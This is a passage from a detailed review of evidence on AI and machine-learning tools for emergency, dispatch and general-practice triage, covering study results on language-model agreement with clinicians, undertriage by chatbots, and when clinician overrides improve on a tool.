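A perfect match has a kappa of 1, and random pairing has a kappa of 0. A high kappa shows that large errors are rare, but the model can still be wrong about most patients. Suppose a hospital's patients are spread evenly over the five levels, so that random pairing gives an average penalty of 4. A model that swaps levels 1 and 2, and also levels 3 and 4, misplaces 80% of patients by one level. Its average penalty is 0.8, so its kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.80, which researchers usually describe as substantial agreement.

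The largest study of this kind comes from Thessaloniki in Greece. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs from 39,375 visits. Emergency physicians, not nurses, had assigned the ESI levels. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with the physicians (κ = 0.467), followed by Gemini 2.5 (0.465) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.402). The other four ranged from 0.304 for Qwen 3 to 0.176 for GPT-5 in instant mode. All seven tended to overtriage. Newer models have since replaced them.

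These scores come from fairly casual use of the models. The single prompt named the ESI without explaining its rules, and also asked for a referral clinic in Greek capital letters and a prediction of admission. Nedos and colleagues excluded answers that didn't fit the format, including 9.6% of DeepSeek's. In a working department, the triage clinician would have had no usable answer for those patients.

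### Looking up guidelines and past cases

A hospital can also supply local knowledge at the moment of use, without retraining the model. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built such a system around DeepSeek-V3 at a large public hospital in Hong Kong. It takes about a minute per patient and works in five steps:

1. The model summarises the nurse's triage note.
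2. It selects up to two relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines.
3. It predicts which specialty will treat the patient, such as surgery.
4. A search finds similar patients of the same age group and specialty among 3,000 past visits.
5. The model weighs the danger signs, the guidelines and the past cases, then gives a category from 1 to 5 with its reasons.

Wong and Wong tested the system on 236 past visits. Two senior triage nurses had graded each case from the written note, and a third had settled their disagreements. The system's kappa was 0.902, compared with 0.801 for DeepSeek-V3 without the lookup, and the two senior nurses agreed with each other at 0.887. After the researchers grouped the categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the lookup cut overtriage from 28.8% of patients to 12.7%, while undertriage stayed between 1% and 2%. The full system did slightly worse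 with the sickest patients, putting 43 of the 46 immediate cases in the right group, whereas the model alone placed all 46 correctly.

Agreement with experts doesn't show who was right, so Wong and Wong also compared the categories with what happened to 226 of the patients. They weighted each error by its likely harm. The counts behind their index are as follows.

| Error | Points each | Nurses at the time | Model alone | Model with lookup |
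|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness, put in the non-urgent group | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed admission or substantial treatment, put in the non-urgent group | 2 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Mild illness, put in the urgent or immediate group | 1 | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| Points per 100 patients | | 19.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

The system's advantage over the nurses comes from seven patients in the second row. Across all errors, it did better than the nurses for 14 patients and worse for 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.29). That test ignores the weights, though, and the system did better in all seven of the more serious cases. The result is promising, but the sample is small. The result also depends on physicians' later decisions, such as whether to admit, which the nurse's category may have influenced.

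Looking up guidelines helped most with category 1 patients, where fixed rules work well, while looking up past cases helped most with categories 3 and 4. But nurses assigned the categories in the past cases and nobody checked them, so the system may repeat the nurses' mistakes, as a model trained on nurses' triage levels does.

DeepSeek-V3 is also out of date, and a stronger model may need the lookup less. In single runs on the same cases, the lookup raised GPT-4o from 0.778 to 0.890 but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 0.840 to 0.890. Wong and Wong suggest running the system in the background while the nurse triages, and alerting a senior nurse only when it detects a possible dangerous error. This is sensible because it targets the seven patients who account for most of the benefit, but their study didn't test it.

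### One turn at a time

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested six models on triage conversations rather than triage notes, which already reflect a nurse's decisions about what to ask and record. The researchers used language models to turn 425 real emergency records into conversations of about 20 turns, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The models being tested saw the first four turns, in which the patient gives the chief complaint (the main reason for coming), and then the rest in four further instalments. They had to assign an ESI level each time.

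On the completed records, the six models' agreement with the correct triage level, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.592 for GPT-5.5 to 0.701 for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model did worse on the conversations, even after reading them in full, and agreement improved little or not at all as the models read more turns.

The researchers then let the models choose when to stop and assign a triage level. Three expert clinicians did the same task on the same 50 simulated conversations. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns, and their kappas ranged from 0.887 to 0.929 according to the abstract, although the detailed results list one of them at 0.943. Most models chose a level earlier. The best model, Google's open Gemma-4-31B, had a kappa of 0.295, compared with 0.280 for GPT-5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two smallest models did barely better than chance.

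Srirag and colleagues propose that the models fix on the chief complaint. A patient might come in about a twisted ankle and mention ten turns later that he blacked out before he fell. The blackout should make the case more urgent, but a model that has fixed on the ankle will leave the level where it was. Three findings support this explanation:

- Deleting the opening turns changed the models' scores, while deleting later turns made almost no difference.
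- The models could find the important facts. Claude and GPT-5.5 both picked out the same warning signs in later turns, and found more of them in sicker patients.
- As the conversation went on, the four open models gave the correct level less probability, typically by a factor of two to six. They apparently became more confident in wrong answers.

The models seem to rely on the content of the chief complaint more than its position, because when the researchers moved it to the end, scores returned to normal once the models reached it. The paper calls this reliance "anchoring", but the term doesn't quite fit, since it normally means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. A simple fix looks unlikely. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the problem, and neither did a majority vote, because the models made similar mistakes. They mostly chose levels 2 and 3, and all six models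 undertriaged level-1 patients.

The patients were simulated, and a conversation built from a record might leave out facts or sound unnatural. But the clinicians got nearly everything right from the same transcripts, so the necessary information was there. The models also showed the same plateau on the 50 conversations that clinicians had written. If anything, the clinicians' scores suggest that the simulated cases were clearer than real ones, on which experts often disagree, as KATE's graders did.

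### Recordings of real patients

Real recordings are scarce, and their results are hard to interpret. In the Korean study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model, at 73.8%, but 72.0% of the patients were urgent, so labelling every patient urgent would have been nearly as accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash did distinguish urgent from non-urgent patients better than that approach would, but it missed about a third of the urgent ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the urgent patients but wrongly labelled 77% of the non-urgent patients urgent. The recordings also excluded patients at the two most urgent levels, because asking them for consent would have delayed their care.

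A French study reports much better results, but they probably include the cases used to train the tool. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, combined a small French language model with decision trees, using recorded interviews and vital signs from 657 patients in Lille. The tool matched a panel of senior physicians in 90.0% of cases. That is the average you get if you combine the 526 training cases, all of which it got right, with the other 131, of which it got about half right. The figure for new patients is therefore closer to 50%. The sample also covers less than 1% of the department's visits and includes only four patients at the most urgent level.

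### Diagnosis is not a place in the queue

The best-known result in this field comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At each of three points in a case, the model and the physicians read the text of the patient's chart so far and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

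| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the chart contained the least information. This is good evidence that a language model can suggest diagnoses from a sparse record. OpenAI has since replaced the model, o1, several times.

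The study didn't test triage in the sense of deciding who goes first, because nobody assigned patients a triage level or compared one patient with another. Priority depends on how much a patient stands to lose by waiting, which a nurse can often judge without a diagnosis. Someone who is grey and sweating with low blood pressure goes to the front whether the cause is a bleeding ulcer or a heart attack. A model can also identify a kidney stone correctly without establishing whether that patient should go before one with pneumonia. Brodeur and colleagues similarly call the experiment a proof of concept because emergency decisions often centre on triage and immediate treatment rather than diagnostic accuracy.

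In triage, it is especially important that a model lists the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses from the first description of the patient, which was not clearly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency study didn't analyse which patients the model got wrong.

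*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) has language models compare emergency patients in pairs and builds an order from the answers, which is closer to what managing a queue requires. But it takes the nurse's ESI level as the correct answer, so it can't show whether a model picks the right patient to see first when two are both at level 3, in the crowded middle of the scale.

### Why the scores differ so much

Even the best model's kappa ranges from 0.295 to 0.902 across the four tests in the table.

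| Study | Best model | What the model read | Who set the correct level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Wong | DeepSeek-V3 with lookup | Triage notes | Senior nurses, from the same notes | 0.902 |
| Srirag and colleagues, records | Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed records | Triage nurses, with the patient present | 0.701 |
| Nedos and colleagues | DeepSeek v3.1 | Age, symptoms, any vital signs | Physicians, with the patient present | 0.467 |
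| Srirag and colleagues, conversations | Gemma-4-31B | Conversation, up to a point the model chose | Triage nurses, with the patient present | 0.295 |

Differences between models can't explain most of this. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.801 in Hong Kong even without the lookup, while its successor v3.1 scored 0.467 in Thessaloniki.

The reference standard probably accounts for part of that gap. In Hong Kong, the senior nurses judged each case from the same note the model was given. In Thessaloniki, the physicians saw the patients in person, so their judgements could rest on signs, such as pallor, that may not have been written down for the model.

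Kappa depends on the mix of patients. If a model is one level off for 40% of patients, its kappa can be 0.9 when patients are spread evenly over the five levels. If 60% are at level 3 and the rest are split between levels 2 and 4, the same error rate gives 0.5, because pairing ratings with patients at random would also come close to the right answers. Wong and Wong deliberately included extra patients from the rarer categories, which tends to raise kappa compared with an ordinary day. Srirag and colleagues spread their cases almost evenly, which makes the kappa of 0.295 look even worse.

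Completed notes also contain hints about the triage level, because a worried nurse asks more questions and takes more measurements. In Thessaloniki, staff mostly left out vital signs when a case was clearly minor, so their absence was itself a hint. In a conversation, a model has to work out for itself which remarks matter.

Within a single study, accuracy still varies widely between models, from 26.9% to 73.8% on the Korean conversations with the bare instruction. But a good score on one task doesn't predict a model's ranking on another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of six on completed records but third when it had to decide during a conversation. A hospital that plans to use a language model during interviews should therefore test that exact model and prompt on its own recorded interviews and disregard scores from finished notes.

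### Models from the second half of 2026

Researchers have begun to publish tests of newer models, mostly on written cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models at 135 decision points, each with the same four possible actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time, compared with 35.6% for always choosing non-urgent care. The right action at 37 points was to ask for more information. GPT-5.6 Sol did so at 10 of these, and no other model did so at more than four. This fits the finding that models settle on an answer too early, and suggests that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-5.5.

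Language models continue to score well on tidy cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a weighted kappa of 0.92 for ChatGPT-5.5 on written questions about breathing problems, although the model undertriaged 8% of the high-risk ones. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but only on 50 invented urology cases.

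Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models on invented and real symptom-checking cases. These "decision models" give a probability for each triage category instead of free text, so their threshold can be adjusted, as with risk-score tools. The best got 72.1% of the invented cases right but agreed with an existing triage algorithm on only 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. The models did better at the narrower task of spotting emergencies early, with an AUC of 0.87. If the user accepts a 5% error rate, the best model can determine whether a case is an emergency for about half of people and leave the rest to a full assessment.

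Srirag and colleagues gave their models a nurse's questions ready-made. *ELICITED* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the model must interview a simulated patient before judging urgency. This is closer to a triage nurse's job, but the simulated patient is based on a completed record, so the model can only find out what a nurse chose to write down.

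## Emergency calls and general-practice requests

A triage nurse who assigns a patient the wrong level can still correct the mistake, because the patient is in the waiting room and may visibly get worse. Staff handling an emergency call or an online request to a general practice cannot see the patient. The information often comes second-hand, and a patient the system ranks too low may stay at home and never be reassessed. The EU's AI Act classes software that prioritises emergency calls as high-risk.

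### Listening for cardiac arrest

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored calls to Copenhagen's emergency line and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics. Once dispatchers recognise an arrest, they can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

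According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software transcribed speech, passed the text to a classifier and gave dispatchers no reasons for its predictions. Every second, it recalculated the probability of an arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, a warning appeared on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

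The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0% of these arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, but it also raised many more false alarms. Dispatchers who suspected an arrest were right 56% of the time, while the software was right only 18% of the time.

Each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the warning. The main analysis covers 654 confirmed arrests.

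| | Warning shown | Warning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). There was also little room for improvement. The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without its warnings, probably because calls that are clear to the software tend to be clear to people too. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the trial's size to detect a 10-point improvement, which would have meant recognising more than 100% of the arrests. The results are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 7 points, so they don't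 prove that the warnings were useless.

Most dispatchers appear to have carried on as before. Those who saw the warning recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who didn't see it.

False alarms are a likely reason, because 82% of the alerts were wrong. The whole centre received about five alerts a day, of which roughly one was a real arrest, and people tend to discount an alarm that is usually false. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not acting on the alerts, and write that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

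If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 54 arrests they missed in the two groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest, increasing the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. The added workload is smaller than the false-alarm rate suggests, because nearly two-thirds of the false alerts were for patients who were getting a full response anyway. Many services would probably accept 28 extra responses for one more recognised arrest if they had the ambulances. But the trial was designed to measure recognition, not survival, so it can't show how many of those 54 patients an earlier response would have saved.

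### Two patients, one ambulance

A Swedish trial had more success by helping dispatchers with a choice they already had to make. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland. A dispatch nurse takes the call and sets the priority, and an ambulance dispatcher assigns the vehicles. Sometimes one ambulance becomes free while two or more lower-priority patients are waiting, and the dispatcher has to choose which patient to send it to first.

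The tool works from the nurse's notes and the answers to the centre's standard questions. For each patient, it predicts four outcomes:

- abnormal findings when the ambulance crew first examines the patient
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the crew
- admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days

It combines these into one score, in which the first outcome counts for half, and marks the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher then confers with the nurses and decides.

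Spangler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,245 decisions about which patient should get the first ambulance to be made with the tool's advice shown or hidden. They judged each decision by the National Early Warning Score, which measures how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score was highest when crews measured it, or if the scores were tied.

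| How staff chose the patient | First ambulance went to the patient with the highest score |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Without the tool | 62.5% |
| With the tool | 68.3% |
| Always following the tool (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

Without the tool, staff did only about 7 points better than chance, which shows how hard it is to judge urgency by phone. The tool nearly doubled that margin. Seeing the tool's advice raised how often staff chose the patient with the highest risk score from 54.0% to 80.9%.

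How the tool gave its advice may explain why staff followed it more than staff did in Copenhagen. The ambulance had to go to one of the waiting patients, so following the tool did not require an extra vehicle. Dispatchers also asked for the comparison when they needed it, instead of having a warning interrupt a call.

Staff were not as good at judging when to trust the tool. It displayed a red mark when its confidence was higher and an orange one when it was lower. The red recommendations would have been correct 78.5% of the time and the orange ones 67.4%, but staff followed both at almost the same rate.

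The size of the benefit is uncertain. The odds ratio for a correct decision was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Spangler and colleagues had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the results could go into a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs with a statistical method that uses random draws, and they acknowledge that a different set of draws can make the result non-significant.

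Dispatchers may also have repeated some comparisons when the tool withheld its advice, which would explain why the group with advice had 660 situations and the other had 585. Patients in the two groups were similar, so this probably had little effect on the result. A more important limit is that the trial measured vital signs on arrival, not whether patients recovered better.

Few other tools of this kind have been tested in live use. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* includes five studies of dispatch support, only one of which was a randomised trial.

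### Who checks an online request

Patients in England sent general practices about 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026, *AI Triage in Primary Care*). In many practices, the online form only collects information, and a receptionist, care navigator or clinician decides what happens next. AI tools also assess the request's urgency and suggest a route, such as a pharmacy, a routine appointment or a same-day appointment with a general practitioner (GP).

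Humans don't seem to review every decision made by AI triage tools in the National Health Service (NHS). *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation of these tools, states that final decisions are still subject to human review, but the NHS Innovation Accelerator describes one product, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, as fully autonomous, meaning that it both triages patients and books their appointments. At a practice in Sutton Coldfield with 54,000 patients, it processed more than 20,000 requests in five months, and 82% of appointments were booked straight after the online assessment (Digital Health's *Midlands GP surgery reduces ‘8am rush’ through online triage*).

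The term "AI" fits some of these products only loosely. Slides published by BCS (2024), the British professional body for computing, describe Smart Triage as rule-based, with optional clinician oversight and no machine learning. Rules are easier to inspect than a trained model because a practice can look up how the system handles chest pain, for example. But they only catch dangers their designers anticipated.

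The NHS is adding AI triage to its national app. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to set a priority. NHS England promises in *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion* that AI-assisted triage will include clinical review.

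If clinicians review only the requests that the tool sends to the practice, nobody checks the advice given to patients whom it directs to a pharmacy or to self-care at home. Undertriage is most likely to go unnoticed among those patients.

### Waiting times and workload in general practice

The largest reported gains come from an NHS-funded evaluation at the Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, which introduced Smart Triage in October 2023. Griffiths (2024) reports in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* that by February 2024 the wait for a pre-bookable appointment had fallen from 11 days to 3, and the practice was providing 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024) reports that calls at peak hours fell by 47% and the share of same-day requests from 62% to 19%.

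These changes are probably connected. A practice that gives most of its appointments to people who ring at 8 a.m. has few left for anyone else. If the software classes most of those requests as able to wait a few days, more appointments can be booked ahead and the queue for them shrinks. Yale's emergency departments probably saved time in a similar way, and the risk is similar. At the Groves, about 43% of requests changed from same-day to later, and waiting times don't measure whether the delay harmed any of those patients.

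The evaluation also compares one practice with its own past, over a few months. A practice that volunteers to reorganise its appointments may have unusually motivated staff, so other practices may not see the same gains.

Evidence for the tool in the NHS App is weaker. NHS England says its trial at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients was successful, with 29% fewer people queuing on the phone. Nobody has independently published that figure, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*. Phone queues may also have shortened only because patients moved to the app, where staff still have to deal with many of their requests. Even so, in July 2026 NHS England announced that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028.

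Older research casts doubt on whether online triage saves staff time. *The Impact of Digital-First Consultations on Workload in General Practice* presents a model in which an online-first system reduces GPs' workload only if fewer than 4% of online contacts are new demand and about half of all requests need just one contact. In the interview study *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, online requests helped with simple matters such as sick notes, but staff often described extra work.

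Triage by people doesn't reliably save work either. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* cites a large randomised trial in which GPs or nurses phoned patients who had asked for a same-day appointment. Those patients had more contacts with primary care over the next 28 days, and the trial found no evidence of lower costs. AI can do some of the sorting, but a patient it sends to the wrong place will still need a second contact.

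*Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* compares urgency ratings from an AI tool, Visiba Triage, with GPs' own ratings for 649 patients who requested same-day appointments in 2024. The ratings agreed in 83.7% of cases across eight urgency levels, and the tool overtriaged more often than it undertriaged. GPs did not reclassify any of the tool's non-urgent cases as emergencies. This is encouraging, but 649 requests to a general practice will include few emergencies. Shaw and colleagues expect to complete their wider evaluation by the end of January 2027.

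### Four studies and four definitions of an error

In an October 2026 review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues looked for studies that followed real patients as they used these tools. Only four studies qualified, all testing rule-based tools.

| Country | Tool compared with | What counted as undertriage | Undertriage | Overtriage |
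|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's assessment | Any level less urgent than the nurse's | 17.2% (151 of 877) | 29% |
| Canada | Physician's assessment | Only missed urgent cases with potential for harm | 2% (9 of 581) | 27% (emergency department patients) |
| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice | Tool advised against calling a doctor when the nurse advised calling | 11% (14 of 126) | 8% |
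| United States | Emergency department visit within 48 hours | Visit without an emergency recommendation | 12.5% (2 of 16) | Not reported |

The range from 2% to 17.2% largely reflects these definitions. In Finland, the tool gave 151 patients (17.2%) a less urgent level than the nurse did. But the researchers classed its advice as unsafe only if the nurse considered the case urgent and the tool recommended non-urgent care or self-care. That happened to 21 patients (2.4%), which is close to the Canadian rate. The Canadian rate is only partly a primary-care result, because 281 of the 581 patients were in emergency departments.

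Definitions also affect overtriage rates. The Dutch comparison had only two possible answers, to call a doctor or not, so recommending an urgent appointment instead of a routine one couldn't count as an error. That probably helps explain why its overtriage rate was 8%, compared with 29% in Finland.

The reviewers tried to make three of the studies comparable by asking only whether each patient needed a health professional or could manage alone. On this measure, the pooled rates were 5.9% for undertriage and 9.6% for overtriage, but the confidence interval for undertriage ran from 0.8% to 32.6%, which is too wide for a practice to use in planning.

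None of the studies reported serious harm caused by a tool, but the review lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four. The Finnish researchers did examine the 21 most worrying assessments and found that none compromised safety. However, nurses in Finland and physicians in Canada also assessed the patients for comparison, so a wrong answer from the tool was unlikely to hurt anyone. Patients don't have that protection when an automated service sends them elsewhere.

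The studies were also too small to rule out rare harm. The three that the reviewers pooled had 1,303 patients in total. Even if researchers had followed every patient and found no serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 430. If AI sorted all 8.3 million online requests that English practices received in October 2025, that rate would mean about 19,000 seriously harmed patients in a month. The real number is probably far lower, but these studies can't establish that. The reviewers also found no eligible study of a tool that uses machine learning or a language model, so the studies provide no direct evidence about such tools.

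### Advice from consumer chatbots

When people ask a chatbot whether they need to go to hospital, no clinician checks the answer. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026 undertriaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from variants of only four written cases, two of asthma attacks and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service undertriaged none. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original four cases to six other models, which undertriaged 17% of the time when they had to choose one of four options in the original format and 50% when they answered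 freely. But every free-text error was advice to get care the same day, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general, though other tests also found dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports undertriage rates on high-risk breathing questions of 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 undertriaged emergencies came with a high confidence rating, so users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot such errors.

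## When a clinician's judgement improves on the tool, and when it does not

In emergency departments and radiology reading rooms, hospitals rely on clinicians to override an AI tool when it is wrong, a safeguard that people who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital don't have. But clinicians also reject correct advice, so a clinician with a tool does better than the tool alone only if the wrong recommendations they correct outnumber the right ones they reject.

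### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a tool recommends the correct triage level for 85% of patients, and the nurse accepts 95% of its correct recommendations. Among 10,000 patients, the tool is right for 8,500 and wrong for 1,500. The nurse accepts 8,075 of the correct recommendations and rejects 425.

- If the nurse corrects 40% of the wrong recommendations, 600 patients move to the right level. The final level is then right for 8,675 patients (86.75%), which is better than the tool alone.
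- If the nurse corrects only 20%, 300 patients move to the right level. The final level is right for 8,375 patients (83.75%), which is worse than if nobody had checked.

In general, let *p* be the tool's accuracy, *a* the share of right advice that the clinician accepts, and *c* the share of wrong advice that the clinician corrects. Their combined accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is higher than *p* when

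*c* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*).

A nurse has to be more selective about overriding a more accurate tool. To improve on a tool that is right 85% of the time, the nurse has to be more than about 5.7 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to reject a right one. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19, so a nurse who rejected 5% of its right recommendations would have to correct 95% of its wrong ones to break even.

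This condition counts every error equally, although a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a needless upgrade. A nurse who upgrades patients freely can lower overall accuracy and still make the department safer. Downgrades can raise accuracy and still make the department less safe, because the harm from one wrong downgrade can outweigh the benefit of many right ones. A hospital could reasonably let nurses raise a recommended level on their own but ask for a second opinion before they lower one.

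Evidence on overrides in live use is scarce, and some of it is discouraging. In the Swedish dispatch trial, staff who saw the tool's advice chose the right patient less often than they would have by always following it, so on that measure their overrides made the choices worse overall.

### Nurses who agreed with TriageGO

In their before-and-after study of TriageGO at Yale, Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool's recommendations. Nurses who often agreed with the tool outperformed it, while those who often disagreed did worse than it.

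Agreeing with the tool more often would not necessarily make nurses more accurate, because a nurse who agreed every time would score exactly the same as the tool. The nurses who scored higher than the tool must have overridden it sometimes and been right more often than wrong when they did.

Differences in the nurses' skill could explain the whole pattern. Taylor and colleagues, quoted in the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?*, raise the possibility that the nurses who often agreed with the tool may simply have had better clinical judgement, whatever it recommended. Suppose each patient is either urgent or not, the tool is right 85% of the time, and two nurses never look at its recommendation and make errors unrelated to its errors. If the first nurse is right 90% of the time, she and the tool are both right for 76.5% of patients and both wrong for 1.5%, so they agree on 78%. If the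 second is right 70% of the time, she agrees with the tool on only 64%. Only the nurse who agrees more often is more accurate than the tool, even though it influenced neither of them.

Differences between patients could produce the same pattern. A nurse who sees many sore throats and sprained ankles will often agree with the tool and usually be right.

A hospital could separate these explanations by checking each nurse's accuracy before the tool's launch. If the nurses who later agreed most with the tool were already the most accurate, their agreement mainly reflects skill. Hiding the tool's recommendation for randomly chosen patients would be a stronger test because it would show how the same nurses perform without it. Until someone does this, managers shouldn't treat a high override rate as a sign of poor triage or press nurses to accept more recommendations.

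### Adding nurses' predictions to a model

The Mount Sinai study in New York, which compared nurses' predictions of admission with a model's, also tested whether the nurses' judgement adds anything to the model's. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, had 574 triage nurses answer one more question at the end of triage: will this patient be admitted, yes or no? They collected answers for 46,912 visits to six hospitals in September and October 2024. (Becker's Hospital Review gives the number of hospitals as seven.)

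The table adds a comparison that the study did not include, which is a guess that every patient will go home.

| Who predicted admission | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Model, threshold 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Model, threshold 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% |
| Model at 50%, combined with nurses | 86.2% | not given | not given |
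| "Everyone goes home" | 80.6% | 0% | 100% |

Adding the nurses' predictions did not improve accuracy, which fell by half a point. The model also predicted admission better than the nurses did. With its threshold set to match the nurses' specificity, it would have identified about 75% of the admitted patients, ten percentage points more than they did.

The last row shows that accuracy is a poor measure when most patients go home. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, 2025) found that nurses in a community emergency department had a higher accuracy, 85.8%, but identified only 36.6% of the patients who were admitted. Those figures imply that about 14% of patients were admitted, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been slightly more accurate than the nurses' predictions.

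The result is weaker evidence against nurses' judgement than it looks, because the model had already used that judgement. Its inputs included the text of the nurse's triage note and the ESI level the nurse had just assigned, which was one of the model's three strongest single predictors. The study therefore tested whether a nurse's yes or no adds anything to what the same nurse had already rated and written down. It did not compare models with and without nurses' input.

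The researchers also combined the predictions crudely. They counted the nurse's answer as a vote and predicted admission when more than half of the votes favoured it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both votes had to be for admission. The nurse could then cancel an admission the model predicted but could not add one it had missed, and at the 50% threshold the model missed 4,986 of 9,123 admissions.

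A better method would account for how sure the nurse is. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses were less accurate than a simple score overall but more accurate when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. That study suggested using the score and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain. The Mount Sinai study could not test this because its nurses answered only yes or no.

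### What nurses see that the record lacks

A triage nurse can see that a patient is grey, too breathless to finish a sentence or in too much pain to sit still. A daughter may mention that her father is not making sense today. The triage level and the note capture some of this, but a busy nurse doesn't write everything down.

Predicting admission is a poor test of whether these observations matter. Admission depends heavily on age and existing illness, which are already in the record, and on whether someone can look after the patient at home. An 85-year-old with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted, and a program can predict that from a few lines of text. But the triage nurse has to decide whether that patient should be seen before a sweating 50-year-old with chest pain. A nurse who is rightly alarmed by a severe allergic reaction and predicts admission is counted as wrong if the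 patient goes home that evening.

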